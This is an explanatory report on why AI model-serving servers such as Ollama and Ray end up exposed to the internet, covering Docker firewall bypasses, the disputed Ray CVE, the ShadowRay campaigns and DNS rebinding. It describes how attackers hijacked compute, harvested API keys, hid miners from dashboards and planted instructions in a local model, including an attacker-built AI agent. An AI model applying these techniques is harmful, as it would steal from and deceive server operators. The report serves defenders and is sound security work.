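# Network exposure of AI model-serving and orchestration servers: default isolation and its operational costs

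## How a model server becomes reachable, and what default isolation means

A model server is a program that loads an AI model and answers requests to run it. Two common examples are Ollama, which many people install on a personal computer, and vLLM, which usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs) in company or rented machines. An orchestration server assigns work to machines, models or tools. It may spread a job over a cluster, forward prompts to several model companies, or let an AI agent read files and send messages. Companies, universities and hobbyists run their own servers when they want to keep data in-house, use an openly published model, or pay for hardware instead of for each request.

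AI model-serving and orchestration servers take requests over a network, and many take them from anyone. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, counted 320,102 publicly reachable services built with 15 programs. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reports that exposures rose by more than 60% over nine months. An exposed server is one that accepts connections from the public internet, whether or not it then asks for a login. An open server is an exposed server that carries out requests without any login.

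One proposed remedy is default isolation, in which software as shipped accepts no unauthenticated connections from other machines until the operator deliberately allows them. Operators would then have to do some work before colleagues, customers or other machines could use the server. The dispute over default isolation is largely about how much work this takes and who should do it.

### The layers of a self-hosted system

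A complete system has several layers, and what a stranger gains depends on which one they reach.

| Layer | What it does | Examples | What is worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | Carries out the model's arithmetic on the hardware | llama.cpp, vLLM | Computing time; the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Model server | Loads models, receives prompts, returns answers | Ollama, vLLM | Computing time, prompts, models |
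| Cluster scheduler | Divides jobs among machines | Ray | Computing time on the whole cluster; the data and keys that jobs use |
| Gateway | Gives many models and providers a single address | LiteLLM | Keys to paid model accounts, records of prompts |
| Agent or workflow tool | Lets a model, or a fixed series of steps, act on other systems | OpenClaw, n8n | Credentials for mail, files and databases |
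| User interface | Provides a chat page or visual editor | Open WebUI, ComfyUI | Conversations, uploaded documents, user accounts |

The boundaries are loose. vLLM is both an engine and a server, and a small installation may have only a model server and a chat page.

The most obvious thing attackers gain from an exposed model server is computing time. Security writers call the use of someone else's model server or model account without permission LLMjacking. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

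A gateway can be a better target than the model server behind it, even if it has no GPU or model of its own, because the credentials it holds can be worth more than the hardware. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) ran a decoy server that recorded what attackers did, and part of it imitated the gateway LiteLLM. Attackers sent it a program that looked for about 80 named settings where operators keep keys, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud, Slack and the payment company Stripe.

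The value of exposed prompts and documents is harder to estimate. In a scan by the security firm Rapid7, 28% of open Ollama servers also held embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a program can search it by meaning (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). Rapid7 suspects that many of those servers support searches of internal documents, though a list of models is not proof.

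### The path of a request

Suppose a researcher rents a machine with a GPU and starts a model server on it inside a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. A stranger elsewhere sends the server a prompt. Six things could stop the prompt: the machine's address, a firewall outside the machine, a firewall on the machine, the container's port settings, the server's bind address and a login.

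The stranger first needs an address. Computers in homes and offices usually have private addresses, which can't be reached from the internet, and share their router's public address. Ubuntu's *Firewall* explains that these computers get online through the machine at the edge of the network, which rewrites outgoing traffic and records each connection so that replies return to the right computer. A stranger's connection matches no record, so it doesn't reach any of these computers unless the owner has set up forwarding or a tunnel. Rented machines often have their own public addresses. Some platforms also provide a route for convenience, and Runpod's *Expose ports* presents the company's web proxy as the easiest way to open a service on a rented GPU machine to outside users.

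The stranger also needs a port, the number that identifies which program on a machine a connection is for. The port is often easy to guess, because Ollama uses 11434 and vLLM uses 8000 by default. Zenity Labs, which ran decoys between February and June 2026, points out that model servers also have well-known paths that a scanner can use to recognise them.

The next layer is the firewall that a cloud company runs in its own network, outside the machine. Defaults vary a good deal between companies. Under AWS's *Security group rules*, a new set of rules admits no incoming traffic until the customer adds a rule. Lambda, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, admits only ping messages and SSH, the standard encrypted remote login, by default, according to its *Firewalls*. Hetzner's cloud firewall also drops incoming traffic, but only once the customer applies it to the server, and Hetzner's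 *FAQ* (2020) warns that a new rule does not cut existing connections. Shadeform, another source of rented GPUs, has no such firewall, and its *Setup Firewall Using UFW* directs customers to the firewall on the machine itself.

That host firewall is ufw ("Uncomplicated Firewall") on most Ubuntu machines, and Ubuntu ships it switched off. Hyperbolic's *Securing Open Ports*, a guide for clusters of rented physical machines, warns that Linux servers often expose services to the public internet by default. It recommends ufw, with an exception for traffic between the cluster's machines.

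If the server runs in a container, the operator must also publish a port, which makes the host forward connections from one of its own ports to a port on the container. Otherwise Docker, the container software most such guides assume, lets only the host and containers on the same internal network connect to it.

The bind address is the network address on which a program listens, and it determines which connections can arrive. A program bound to loopback (127.0.0.1, or "localhost") receives connections only from the same machine. A program bound to all interfaces (0.0.0.0) listens on every IPv4 address the machine has. Each container has its own loopback, so a model server that listens on loopback inside its container receives nothing through a published port. People who prepare server containers therefore normally choose all interfaces, and the rule that publishes the port then determines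 who can connect.

The login is the last check, and without one the server will run a stranger's prompt. The server may require a key, or the operator may put an authenticating proxy in front of it, a program that checks who is sending a request before passing it on. A key protects less on an unencrypted connection, where anyone along the route can read it, and Hou and colleagues found that more than 40% of the services in their study used plain HTTP.

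### Why a blocked port can stay open

An operator can block port 11434 in ufw, publish the same port with Docker, and leave it open to the whole internet. This happens because Linux translates a packet's address before filtering it, and a Docker rule at that stage changes the destination from the host to the container. Linux then forwards the packet, and the ufw rule is never applied to it because that rule covers only traffic that ends at the host. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* describes the two tools as incompatible and the result as "effectively ignoring your firewall configuration".

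Docker publishes a port on every address of the host, over IPv4 and IPv6, unless the operator specifies an address. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that this is "insecure by default". As Cornelißen points out, Ollama's own Docker example publishes its port this way. Ollama listens only on loopback after a plain installation, but it can become reachable from other machines when someone copies the container instructions.

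If a researcher rents a GPU from Shadeform or Hyperbolic, follows the company's ufw guide, and then runs a model server in a container with an ordinary published port, the only barrier left may be a login, which the server may not have.

The simplest fix is to publish the port only on loopback. An administrator can also make loopback Docker's default for published ports, but services under Swarm, Docker's clustering mode, ignore that setting and always use all interfaces. Before Docker 28.0.0, other machines on the same network switch could reach even a port published on loopback.

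Allowing access from only a few outside addresses takes more work. Docker checks the operator's own rules, kept in a list called DOCKER-USER, before its own. Address translation has already happened by then, so, according to Docker, a rule must match the container's internal address and port or use an extension that may slow traffic. Turning off Docker's firewall rules altogether cuts containers off from the internet and gives hosts on the local network access to every container port. A firewall outside the machine avoids these difficulties because it drops unwanted packets before Docker can redirect them.

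Publishing a port can also hide who connected. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that standard port mapping replaces each caller's address with that of the container's internal gateway, without any error message. The logs look complete but show the same address for every caller. A server that relaxes its checks for local addresses would also relax them for outside callers.

### Listening, reachable, open, compromised

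News reports and research papers often treat four conditions as one. Listening on all interfaces is only a setting inside a machine, and a model server configured this way still receives no requests from the internet if it is behind a new AWS security group. A server that listens only on loopback can also receive outside requests if a tunnel or proxy on the same machine forwards them.

An outsider can test whether a server is reachable from the internet by trying to connect to it. The result shows what the operator did, but it may show little about the vendor's default settings. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default, but both Hammouchi and Lenzini and Cornelißen report that it listens on loopback until someone changes the setting. The difference matters for policy because a new default can do little about servers that operators opened on purpose.

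Many reachable servers do not give usable responses to requests made without a login. Hou and colleagues sent such requests to samples of servers running each program and got usable responses from 309 of 384 Ollama servers (about 80%), but from only 10 of 362 vLLM servers and 2 of 381 servers running the chat interface Open WebUI. The remaining servers may not all have required a login, because some refused access while others reported that the requested page did not exist. Estimates also depend on how "no login" is measured. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, cites a count of 36,769 exposed AI services, of which only 2% had a login at the level of the web connection. The other 98% may include chat interfaces with their own sign-in pages, so the count does not show how many servers were open.

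Compromise is even harder to establish from outside. According to Cornelißen, Rapid7's scan of 10 November 2026 found signs of outside access in the model lists of 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%). Many of these signs were markers left by strangers, or models that strangers had made the server fetch from their own addresses. On 55 servers, the model names contained coded paths to files such as password lists, which is evidence that someone tried to access those files but not that they succeeded. A clean list proves little, since an intruder can delete entries. A stranger who only sends prompts to an open server needs no software flaw and may leave the machine unchanged, while the owner pays for the electricity or rented hours.

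### Five measures of default isolation

A vendor can build default isolation from five measures and can adopt each one independently. The first alone meets the definition on a single machine. The others matter more once someone has a reason to open the server to the network.

Loopback binding blocks every direct connection from another machine, including the owner's laptop or phone, a colleague's computer, and other machines in a cluster that need to reach the server. Programs on the same machine, including web browsers, can still connect. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in NVIDIA's agent software that exposed a local Ollama server with no login to DNS rebinding. In this attack, a web page's domain name is switched to a local address, so the visitor's browser sends the attacker's requests to the local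 server. The attacker could then plant lasting instructions in the model.

A vendor can also make the program refuse to listen beyond loopback until the operator has configured a login. This prevents the most common mistake, where changing one setting opens a private server to others. But it also interrupts quick tests on an office network and breaks installation scripts that set an address but no key, as well as older client programs that have nowhere to enter a key. The check doesn't catch a server exposed through a proxy on the same machine, because the server still listens on loopback and every outside request appears to come from there.

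Separating the control interface from the request interface prevents people who may only send prompts from replacing the model that everyone else uses. The request interface answers prompts, while the control interface changes the server or runs code on it, for instance by loading models, submitting jobs or editing settings. Many programs put both at one address. In the Ollama sample of Hou and colleagues, 57% of servers responded to requests for a chat answer, 67% to requests to download a model and 28% to requests to delete one. The team describes its probes as non-destructive, so the last figure counts responses, not deleted models. Separation would disrupt chat pages and scripts that manage models through the same connection, which would need a second address or key.

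Authenticating and encrypting traffic between machines stops an intruder on the internal network from joining a cluster, sending it commands or reading the data passing through it. Private networks often lack other protection. Hetzner, for example, does not let its firewall filter them because it considers them "secure". Authentication and encryption add administrative work, because every machine needs a certificate or key, someone has to renew them, and a cluster that adds machines automatically must also issue credentials automatically. An expired certificate can stop a long job.

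Outbound control limits which outside addresses a server may contact. It stops the server from downloading a stranger's model, contacting a cryptocurrency mining service, or sending stolen keys to a collection point. It also interrupts legitimate model downloads, software updates and the tool calls that people run agents for, so somebody has to keep a list of permitted addresses up to date. AWS and Hetzner both allow all outgoing traffic until the customer restricts it. The credential-stealing program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured would have put what it found into the server's ordinary reply, which a rule about new outgoing connections does not stop.

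### Software or network: the two positions

The argument for isolating software by default is that some operators will predictably fail to secure it. Hammouchi and Lenzini observe that makers of AI serving software tend to assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. One of their examples is Ray's dashboard, which has no login because its makers expect a firewall around the cluster. When operators don't provide that network, exposure is what Hammouchi and Lenzini call "the predictable default outcome". Hou and colleagues explain why careful developers also expose servers. Developers take "local" to mean safe, then move the program into a container or forward a port, and the assumption no longer holds. Hou and colleagues advise vendors to bind every interface to loopback unless the operator configures otherwise, and to require a login or confirmation for sensitive functions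 even in local tests.

Docker (2025) tightened default isolation in version 28. In older versions on some Linux hosts, other machines on the local network could reach container ports that nobody had published, and users had complained about this for years. Docker closed that route, saying that its software had moved from single machines into complex environments and should no longer rely on users to configure their own firewalls. People who connected directly to containers across an office network lost that access, but Docker gave them ways to restore it. Docker predicted that most users would notice no difference, though this is the vendor's own forecast. The change was modest because it left published ports open on all addresses, which is how containers become exposed to the internet.

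People who would leave isolation to the network argue first that a server exists to accept connections. In a GitHub discussion of Docker's defaults, a user who wanted a safer setting was asked, "why do you publish their ports at all?" Another participant had written convoluted firewall rules for a build server that only two offices should reach. Loopback would have shut out the offices and a port open to all would have let in everyone, so someone who knew the network had to write the rule. A boundary around a whole cluster also protects every program inside it, including those with poor logins, and an administrator can inspect it in one place. Barriers built into the programs add keys and settings, and each can break a job that used to work.

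Supporters of the network boundary also worry about false assurance. An operator who sees "127.0.0.1" in a configuration file may skip the firewall, but on older versions of Docker, other machines on the same switch could still connect. The worry is sound, but it applies to network barriers as well. The ufw firewall, for example, can list a port as blocked while Docker lets the traffic through.

The value of a loopback default therefore depends on where the model server runs, but the vendor ships the same package to machines with and without a firewall. On AWS or Lambda, a server that listens on all interfaces can't be reached from the internet until the customer opens a port, so a loopback default adds little such protection relative to the configuration work it causes. On a machine with a public address and no firewall in front of it, the software's default is the only barrier until the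 operator adds another.

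## Ray: isolation left to the operator

Ray is an open-source program that runs Python code across many machines. AI teams use it to train, adjust and serve models that are too large or too slow for one computer. It was downloaded about 15 million times in 30 days in autumn 2026, including downloads by automated build systems, according to pepy.tech's *ray*. The company Anyscale maintains Ray and sells a hosted version.

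For most of Ray's history, anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could run code on it. Anyscale defended this as intended behavior, arguing that operators should block untrusted users at the network level. Attackers have targeted exposed clusters since at least early 2024.

### Why an open Ray server gives away the cluster

A Ray cluster has one head node and usually several worker nodes. A node is a machine or, on the container platform Kubernetes, a pod (a group of containers that run together). According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, the head node can do the same work as any other node, but it also runs the processes that manage the cluster. One of these is the autoscaler, which adds and removes workers as demand changes.

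Suppose a researcher wants to compare 200 settings for a training run. The researcher writes a Python script on a laptop and sends it to the head node as a job. The head node starts the script, which splits the work into tasks. Ray assigns the tasks to nodes with free processors or GPUs and returns the results. Much of Ray's appeal is that nobody has to install the script on the cluster first.

Outside users can reach a Ray cluster through three services. The dashboard, normally on port 8265, is a web page that shows the cluster's jobs, logs and load. Ray Jobs runs alongside it and accepts complete scripts. Ray Client lets someone work interactively from a laptop while the code runs on the cluster. According to Ray's *Security*, anyone who can use these services has full access to the cluster and to the machines it runs on.

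Ray users submit programs for the cluster to run, so the request interface is also the control interface. Anyscale could not separate the two without removing Ray's main function. Anyone who can submit a job without a login can read the files and keys that the cluster's own jobs use, and can start programs on its GPUs. By contrast, a stranger who reaches a model server's request interface can send prompts but needs something more to take over the machine. Traffic between a Ray cluster's machines is also sensitive, because Ray sends Python objects in a format that can run code when a program loads them.

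The maintainers therefore put the security boundary around the whole cluster. They make the people who provide the machines responsible for isolating the network, and the developers responsible for running only code they trust. They write that Ray does not differentiate between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". Ray also does not isolate jobs from one another or limit what each developer may do, so two teams that should not see each other's data need two clusters.

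Some operators cannot build that boundary. An early version of Ray's *Security* acknowledged that a secured network "is not always feasible" and offered a login for Redis, a database that Ray then used internally. In the forum thread *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a user explained that firewall rules would require administrator rights, a request to the system manager and knowledge of which ports to cover. The user had tried without success to keep Ray on loopback and link the machines through SSH. In *Securing the Ray clusters*, someone asked whether Ray would get its own login and was told that it had none and that there were probably no plans to add one.

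### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In November 2023, five flaws in Ray were added to CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex had reported them. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing login on job submission, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) gives the maintainers' reasons for leaving the Ray dashboard without a login. Their best argument is that the missing login gives no new privileges to someone who can already send requests to the dashboard. A security flaw normally lets people do something they had no right to do, but in Anyscale's view, this person is already inside the security boundary and entitled to run any program there.

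Anyscale also feared that users might trust a login too much and neglect the network, creating "the facade of security". But in the same post it granted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised a login in a future release, as an additional layer. The maintainers also regarded adding a login as complex and likely to break existing installations, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024.

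Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, argues that the AI specialists who use Ray are rarely security specialists. The industry experts it consulted did not know that the dashboard accepted jobs, and Ray's Kubernetes guide encouraged people to expose it. A boundary that exists only in the documentation does not protect operators who have not read that page. Anyscale points out in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* that the clusters it hosted for customers did have authentication, which lends this argument some support.

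It is harder to establish who made these servers reachable. Oligo Security states that the dashboard always listens on all interfaces, yet the same article advises readers not to choose that setting for convenience. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, a post for Anyscale, tells users to look for the setting in configuration files, container images and Kubernetes packages. In many cases, then, the person who prepared the configuration probably made the decision, and someone else may have been running the cluster. The setting met a need, because a head node that listens only on loopback inside its container cannot receive a job from a researcher's laptop.

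Both sides describe the same behaviour but disagree about whether it is a defect. Anyscale's reasoning is sound for a cluster on a closed network, but it is of little help to an operator who wrongly believes the network is closed. A login would have given that operator a second layer of protection.

### A warning that no upgrade clears

Because Anyscale objected, the catalogue marks CVE-2023-48022 as "disputed". The label means only that the catalogue's maintainers take no position on who is right. Many companies rely on scanners that check their software packages against databases of known flaws. Oligo Security found that many scanners ignored disputed entries and that OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, did not contain this one. As a result, a company could run an open Ray server without its scanner reporting the flaw.

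Scanner coverage improved after the attacks became public. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), a scanner check dated 19 April 2024, came nearly five months after the catalogue entry. It recommends reviewing the security boundary and adding layers of defence, because there was no corrected version to install. GitLab's dependency scanning now includes the entry.

OSV has since added the entry too, but a scanner that uses it can still mislead. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) was still marked as disputed. It lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected and names no version that fixes the problem. A tool that follows the list literally will pass version 2.9, which had no login either. A tool that flags every version will warn the operator permanently, even about a cluster behind a good firewall, because a list of packages does not show the firewall. Part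 of the problem is that the catalogue is better suited to defects that a new version removes than to a disputed design.

### ShadowRay, 2024

In March 2024, Oligo Security disclosed attacks it named ShadowRay, which it described as the first known campaign against AI workloads through weaknesses in AI infrastructure. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, most already running cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave the attackers continuing remote access. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), from the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 315 affected hosts that month.

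It is uncertain when the attacks began. The first miner Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Oligo's claim that the attacks had lasted seven months rests on an internet address that had accepted connections since 5 September 2023. This shows that a port was open, but not that anyone had broken in.

Attackers could reach more than computing time. Oligo found passwords for production databases, private SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and Stripe. Other tokens gave write access to accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where an attacker could have replaced a company's published model with an altered one. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. Oligo showed only that attackers could have taken most of these secrets. It had stronger evidence for password hashes, the scrambled form in which a machine stores its users' passwords, because the clusters' job histories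 recorded successful attempts to read them.

Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports can be reached from outside. A script on the cluster uses a server run by Anyscale to try the ports, and reports any that respond. Anyscale acknowledges that a clean result is no guarantee, because a router may forward a different outside port to Ray, and that a warning does not establish that the program responding is Ray or that it lacks a login. Operators who had never heard of the dispute had no reason to run the tool, so it suited those who already suspected a problem.

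### ShadowRay 2.0

Clusters were still open 20 months later. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report for Oligo, describes a new group of attackers who exploited the same lack of a login, possibly from September 2024. The report gives a count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but this figure includes decoys and doesn't measure how many servers were open.

The attackers got in by submitting jobs. They first sent a small job to many addresses. Each job that ran contacted a server the attackers were watching, so they learned where their code would work. When a later job failed, they found the reason in the dashboard's logs, corrected the job and tried again. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from leftover explanatory comments that a language model had written some of the code.

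Once inside, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to spread their program across the cluster. Ray allows a job to pin a task to a particular machine, and the attackers' job listed every live node and pinned a copy of the program to each one. Authentication and encryption between the nodes would not have prevented this, because the instructions came from the cluster's own head node.

The program then measured the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested about 60% of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the attackers chose that share to keep the owner's work running and avoid an investigation. They observed one cluster of more than a thousand nodes with 60% of its capacity fully in use. Other intrusions were less discreet, and some attackers shut down legitimate work along with rival miners.

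Attackers particularly targeted clusters with NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU. On one of them, the mining program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use. An operator who checked only the dashboard would have thought the machine was idle.

Besides mining cryptocurrency, the attackers took a database password from the settings of a running job and used compromised clusters to look for new ones. They also had a tool for overloading websites. On one server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets that the attackers could access.

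A required login would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs. Restricting outbound traffic would have helped less. The miners used encrypted connections on the same port as ordinary websites, so a port-based rule would have let them through. A list of permitted destinations could have blocked the mining service, but the attackers kept their programs on GitLab and then on GitHub, and many AI teams need access to both. When GitHub closed one account on 17 November 2025, the attackers opened another within two hours.

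### Token authentication arrives in stages

Anyscale promised a login for Ray four months before the first ShadowRay disclosure, although SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* credits that disclosure with making the maintainers reconsider. The login arrived two years after the promise, with version 2.52.0 in late November 2025. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) called it "a missing layer" in Ray's security, a considerable change from the position in 2023.

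The token is a single secret that the whole cluster shares. Every request must include it, whether from a user's laptop or from another node, and the receiving node compares it with the token the cluster started with. Dashboard users paste the token into a form. Ray's *Token Authentication* explains that the browser then keeps it for up to 30 days in a cookie that scripts on the page cannot read.

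Saglam wrote that the feature would ship as "opt-out", but version 2.52.0 shipped with it turned off. Within days, a separate GCVE entry, *GHSA-GX77-XGC2-4888* (2025), listed that default as a flaw. Anyscale has since turned the feature on in stages.

| Ray version | Ray on a single machine | Ray across several machines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | No token authentication | No token authentication |
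| 2.52.0 (November 2025) | Off unless the operator turns it on | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59.0 (October 2026) | On when a script starts Ray; on for a manually started head node only if a token already exists | Operator must set it up on every node |
| 2.61 (planned) | On | On |

The newest version of Ray on PyPI, the public Python package repository, was 2.60.1 in late November 2026. Token authentication is therefore on by default for a developer's script on a laptop, but not for every cluster. According to Ray's documentation for the current release, an operator who starts a head node by hand on a machine with no token gets a warning and an unauthenticated cluster. Ray still does not isolate by default the kind of installation that the ShadowRay attackers wanted most.

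Even the complete default will take time to spread. The two most downloaded versions in pepy.tech's quarterly figures, 2.56.1 and 2.55.1, predate the change. That is partly because 2.59.0 had just come out, but teams also pin versions in their container images and may not update them for a long time.

### What breaks when the token is on

A script that starts its own Ray on one machine needs no changes, because Ray creates the token and finds it again. The work begins with the second machine. Ray's documentation for version 2.61 describes these consequences:

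- A head node started by hand will refuse to run until someone has created a token. Every worker and every laptop that submits jobs needs a copy.
- Ray on Spark, a widely used system for processing large datasets, does not distribute the token. If the workers lack it, setup fails after about two minutes.
- Monitoring programs that collect Ray's performance figures lose access unless they have the token or the operator exempts those figures.
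- A cluster that opts out must do so on every node and client. It will also reject dashboard requests to which a proxy has added its own login header, so the operator has to strip the header or turn tokens on.

Machines with mismatched settings never fall back to an open connection. That is the safe choice, but a job fails if the operator forgets to configure one machine. In the current release, a head node picks up an existing token automatically but a worker does not, so a worker can fail to join a head node on the same computer.

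Some of this work can be automated. From version 2.61, Ray's tool for launching clusters on rented machines will copy the token to each node, including nodes the autoscaler adds later. KubeRay, which manages Ray on Kubernetes, can create and distribute tokens, and Anyscale has added automatic certificates, network rules and logins based on Kubernetes roles to its recent versions. Platform companies have also begun to supply the closed network that Ray's maintainers have always asked for. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes isolation that the company's OpenShift AI platform applies to every new Ray cluster. Teams that start Ray by hand on a few machines of their own have the most work to do and are the least likely to have a platform department.

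The token's weaknesses partly support Anyscale's old worry about false assurance. The token does not expire, and Ray stores it as plain text. Everyone shares it, so it cannot show who submitted a job, and removing a former colleague's access requires restarting the cluster with a new token and distributing it. An operator makes the mistake Anyscale predicted if they see a login form and then open the dashboard to the internet over plain HTTP, which exposes the token in transit. But the same operator could also have opened the dashboard without a token, which would have exposed it to every scanner instead of only to people who can watch the traffic.

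### The cost of encryption

Encryption between Ray's nodes is a separate feature and is off by default. Ray's *TLS Authentication* warns that it reduces performance. In the maintainers' tests, the slowdown was large for small workloads and relatively smaller for large ones. This pattern is plausible, since a job made up of many brief tasks spends more of its time exchanging messages than one that computes for hours between messages. The document gives no percentages and says the exact slowdown depends on the workload, so a team would have to measure its own jobs. Teams that run thousands of short tasks have the most reason to object to encryption as a default.

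Encryption also requires operators to manage certificates. On Kubernetes each pod needs its own, because worker pods have no predictable names that a shared certificate could cover. The maintainers' example generates the certificates automatically but keeps the master signing key inside the cluster, which they warn against in production. They also tell operators not to treat encryption as a substitute for an isolated network. A team that already runs its cluster on a private network may reasonably decide that the added protection does not justify slower jobs.

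### How a web page can reach a local Ray

CVE-2025-62593 let a web page submit a job to Ray on the visitor's own computer, even if Ray listened only on loopback. A developer running Ray on a laptop had only to open the page or load a malicious advertisement. Anyscale fixed the flaw in Ray 2.52.0, the release that introduced token authentication.

The attack relies on the browser, which runs code from every site a person visits and can connect to loopback. Two barriers should have kept that code away from Ray. One was Ray's own check of the User-Agent header, which identifies the browser. In all common browsers this header begins with "Mozilla", so Ray refused job requests whose header began that way. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) explains that the check failed because the web standard allows a page's code to change the header, and Firefox and Safari follow the standard. Chrome does not,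 which OSV attributes to a bug, so Chrome users were safe from this attack.

The other barrier is the browser's same-origin policy, which restricts how a page's code can interact with other sites. The attackers get around it with DNS rebinding, which also threatened local Ollama servers behind NVIDIA's agent software. They point their own domain name at the developer's machine. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats Ray as part of the attackers' site and delivers the job, which Ray runs with the developer's permissions.

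On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Saglam accepts the listing as accurate but names no victims and gives no numbers, so the scale of the attacks is unclear. There is better evidence that the method works, because the researcher who reported the flaw carried out the attack successfully several times on Macs on different home networks, according to OSV.

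Anyscale replaced the label check with stricter controls on requests from browsers. Saglam still recommends adding the token, even on a laptop, because its protection does not depend on the browser working correctly. A hostile page may be able to send a request to Ray, but it cannot read or guess the token.

Saglam also recommends loopback, and describes a dashboard open to the home or office network as "the exact position CVE-2025-62593 was exploited from". This seems inconsistent with the rest of the post, in which the browser connects to Ray on the developer's own machine. Loopback is worth using because it blocks other computers on the network, but it does not block a stranger's code in the developer's browser or another user's programs on a shared computer. Ray's documentation addresses the shared-computer case, stating that local use assumes a machine with one user or with users who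 all trust each other.

The browser route is also a problem for Anyscale's 2023 position that anyone who can send a request to the dashboard is already entitled to run code on the cluster, because a browser inside the network can send that request on behalf of someone outside it. According to OSV, an employee's browser can carry the same attack to a Ray cluster elsewhere on a private company network, where a firewall at the edge would detect only a web page loading.

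## Ollama: a local default that operators undo

Ollama is a free program that downloads openly published language models and runs them on the user's computer. A plain installation uses loopback binding, which many Ray clusters lacked, so it accepts connections only from that computer. Ollama is still among the most frequently exposed model servers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports about 175,000 reachable hosts over 293 days of scans with Censys. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), from the internet-scanning service LeakIX, reports that 12,269 Ollama servers answered requests from anyone, without a login.

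Most of these servers became reachable because someone changed or bypassed the default. Sometimes that was the owner, and sometimes it was the author of a container command or the developer of another program. Ollama has no built-in login, so nothing in the program protects a server once it is reachable.

### The native program and the container

According to Ollama's *FAQ*, the program listens on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, until the user changes the OLLAMA_HOST setting. Hou and colleagues are among those who describe Ollama as open by default, which is wrong for the native program, installed directly on the operating system. A dated copy of the FAQ shows that the statement about the address goes back to October 2023, so an older default does not explain the mistake in recent papers. The package for NixOS, a version of Linux, uses the same address.

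The claim is more accurate for the container image. Ollama's current Docker instructions publish port 11434 without specifying a host address, so Docker opens it on all of the host's addresses. The command in Ollama's original announcement of the image also published the port.

tianpan.co's *175,000 Ollama Servers Are Exposed to the Public Internet* blames the bind address inside the container, which is 0.0.0.0. Without a published port, that setting exposes nothing to the internet. The outcome depends on how someone starts Ollama:

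| How someone starts Ollama | Who can connect, if no outside firewall intervenes |
|---|---|
| Native program, unchanged | Programs on the same machine |
| Native program with OLLAMA_HOST set to 0.0.0.0 | Any machine that can reach the host, unless the host's own firewall blocks the port |
| Container, official command | Any machine that can reach the host, even if ufw blocks the port |
| Container, port published on 127.0.0.1 | Programs on the same machine, plus machines on the same switch before Docker 28.0.0 |
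| Container, no published port | The host and containers on the same internal network |

Some independent guides are more careful than Ollama's own. A Docker tutorial from the German hosting company centron publishes the port on loopback only. TechSparx's *Self-hosting Ollama, in Docker, to support Local AI features* advises leaving the port unpublished if only other containers will use the server. But Unraid's *Ollama*, a template for home servers, maps the port as the official command does.

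Ollama could make its own command safer by adding "127.0.0.1:" before the port. Anyone who wanted to reach the container from another machine would then have to remove this prefix, and the page would have to explain it. It is unclear how many servers this change would have kept private. LeakIX writes that most people run Ollama through Docker with default settings, but it gives no figures. Docker and non-Docker installations also use the same port, so the port number doesn't distinguish them.

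### Why people open it

Ollama's loopback default blocks connections from other machines. Digital Citizen's *How to Expose Ollama to the Network on Windows* lists the usual reasons for opening the server, which are to reach it from a second PC, a phone, or a chat interface such as Open WebUI running elsewhere. centron's *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026) explains that if the default is unchanged, the second machine reports "connection refused" however the user configures it. Users then look up the error and find OLLAMA_HOST, the environment variable that changes the default.

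Digital Citizen says the whole change takes under two minutes. The centron tutorial warns that it "turns an unauthenticated local API into an unauthenticated network API" (an API is the interface through which programs send requests).

This problem can arise even when the chat page and Ollama run on the same computer. If Open WebUI runs in a container and Ollama runs natively, the chat page can't reach Ollama, because the container has its own loopback. Setting Ollama to listen on all interfaces fixes this, but it also lets any other machine that can reach the host connect to Ollama. Running both programs in containers on one internal network would avoid the exposure, but the user has to know this is possible.

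People at home often want to run a model on their most powerful machine and chat with it from a lighter one. The documentation for TrustGraph, another AI program, notes that a desktop cools better than a laptop with similar hardware. It tells readers to set OLLAMA_HOST, which it calls the most important setting, to 0.0.0.0 on the machine that runs the models. The risk is usually modest on a home network because the router does not forward outside connections to the desktop. On a rented machine with a public address and no firewall, the same setting exposes the server to the internet.

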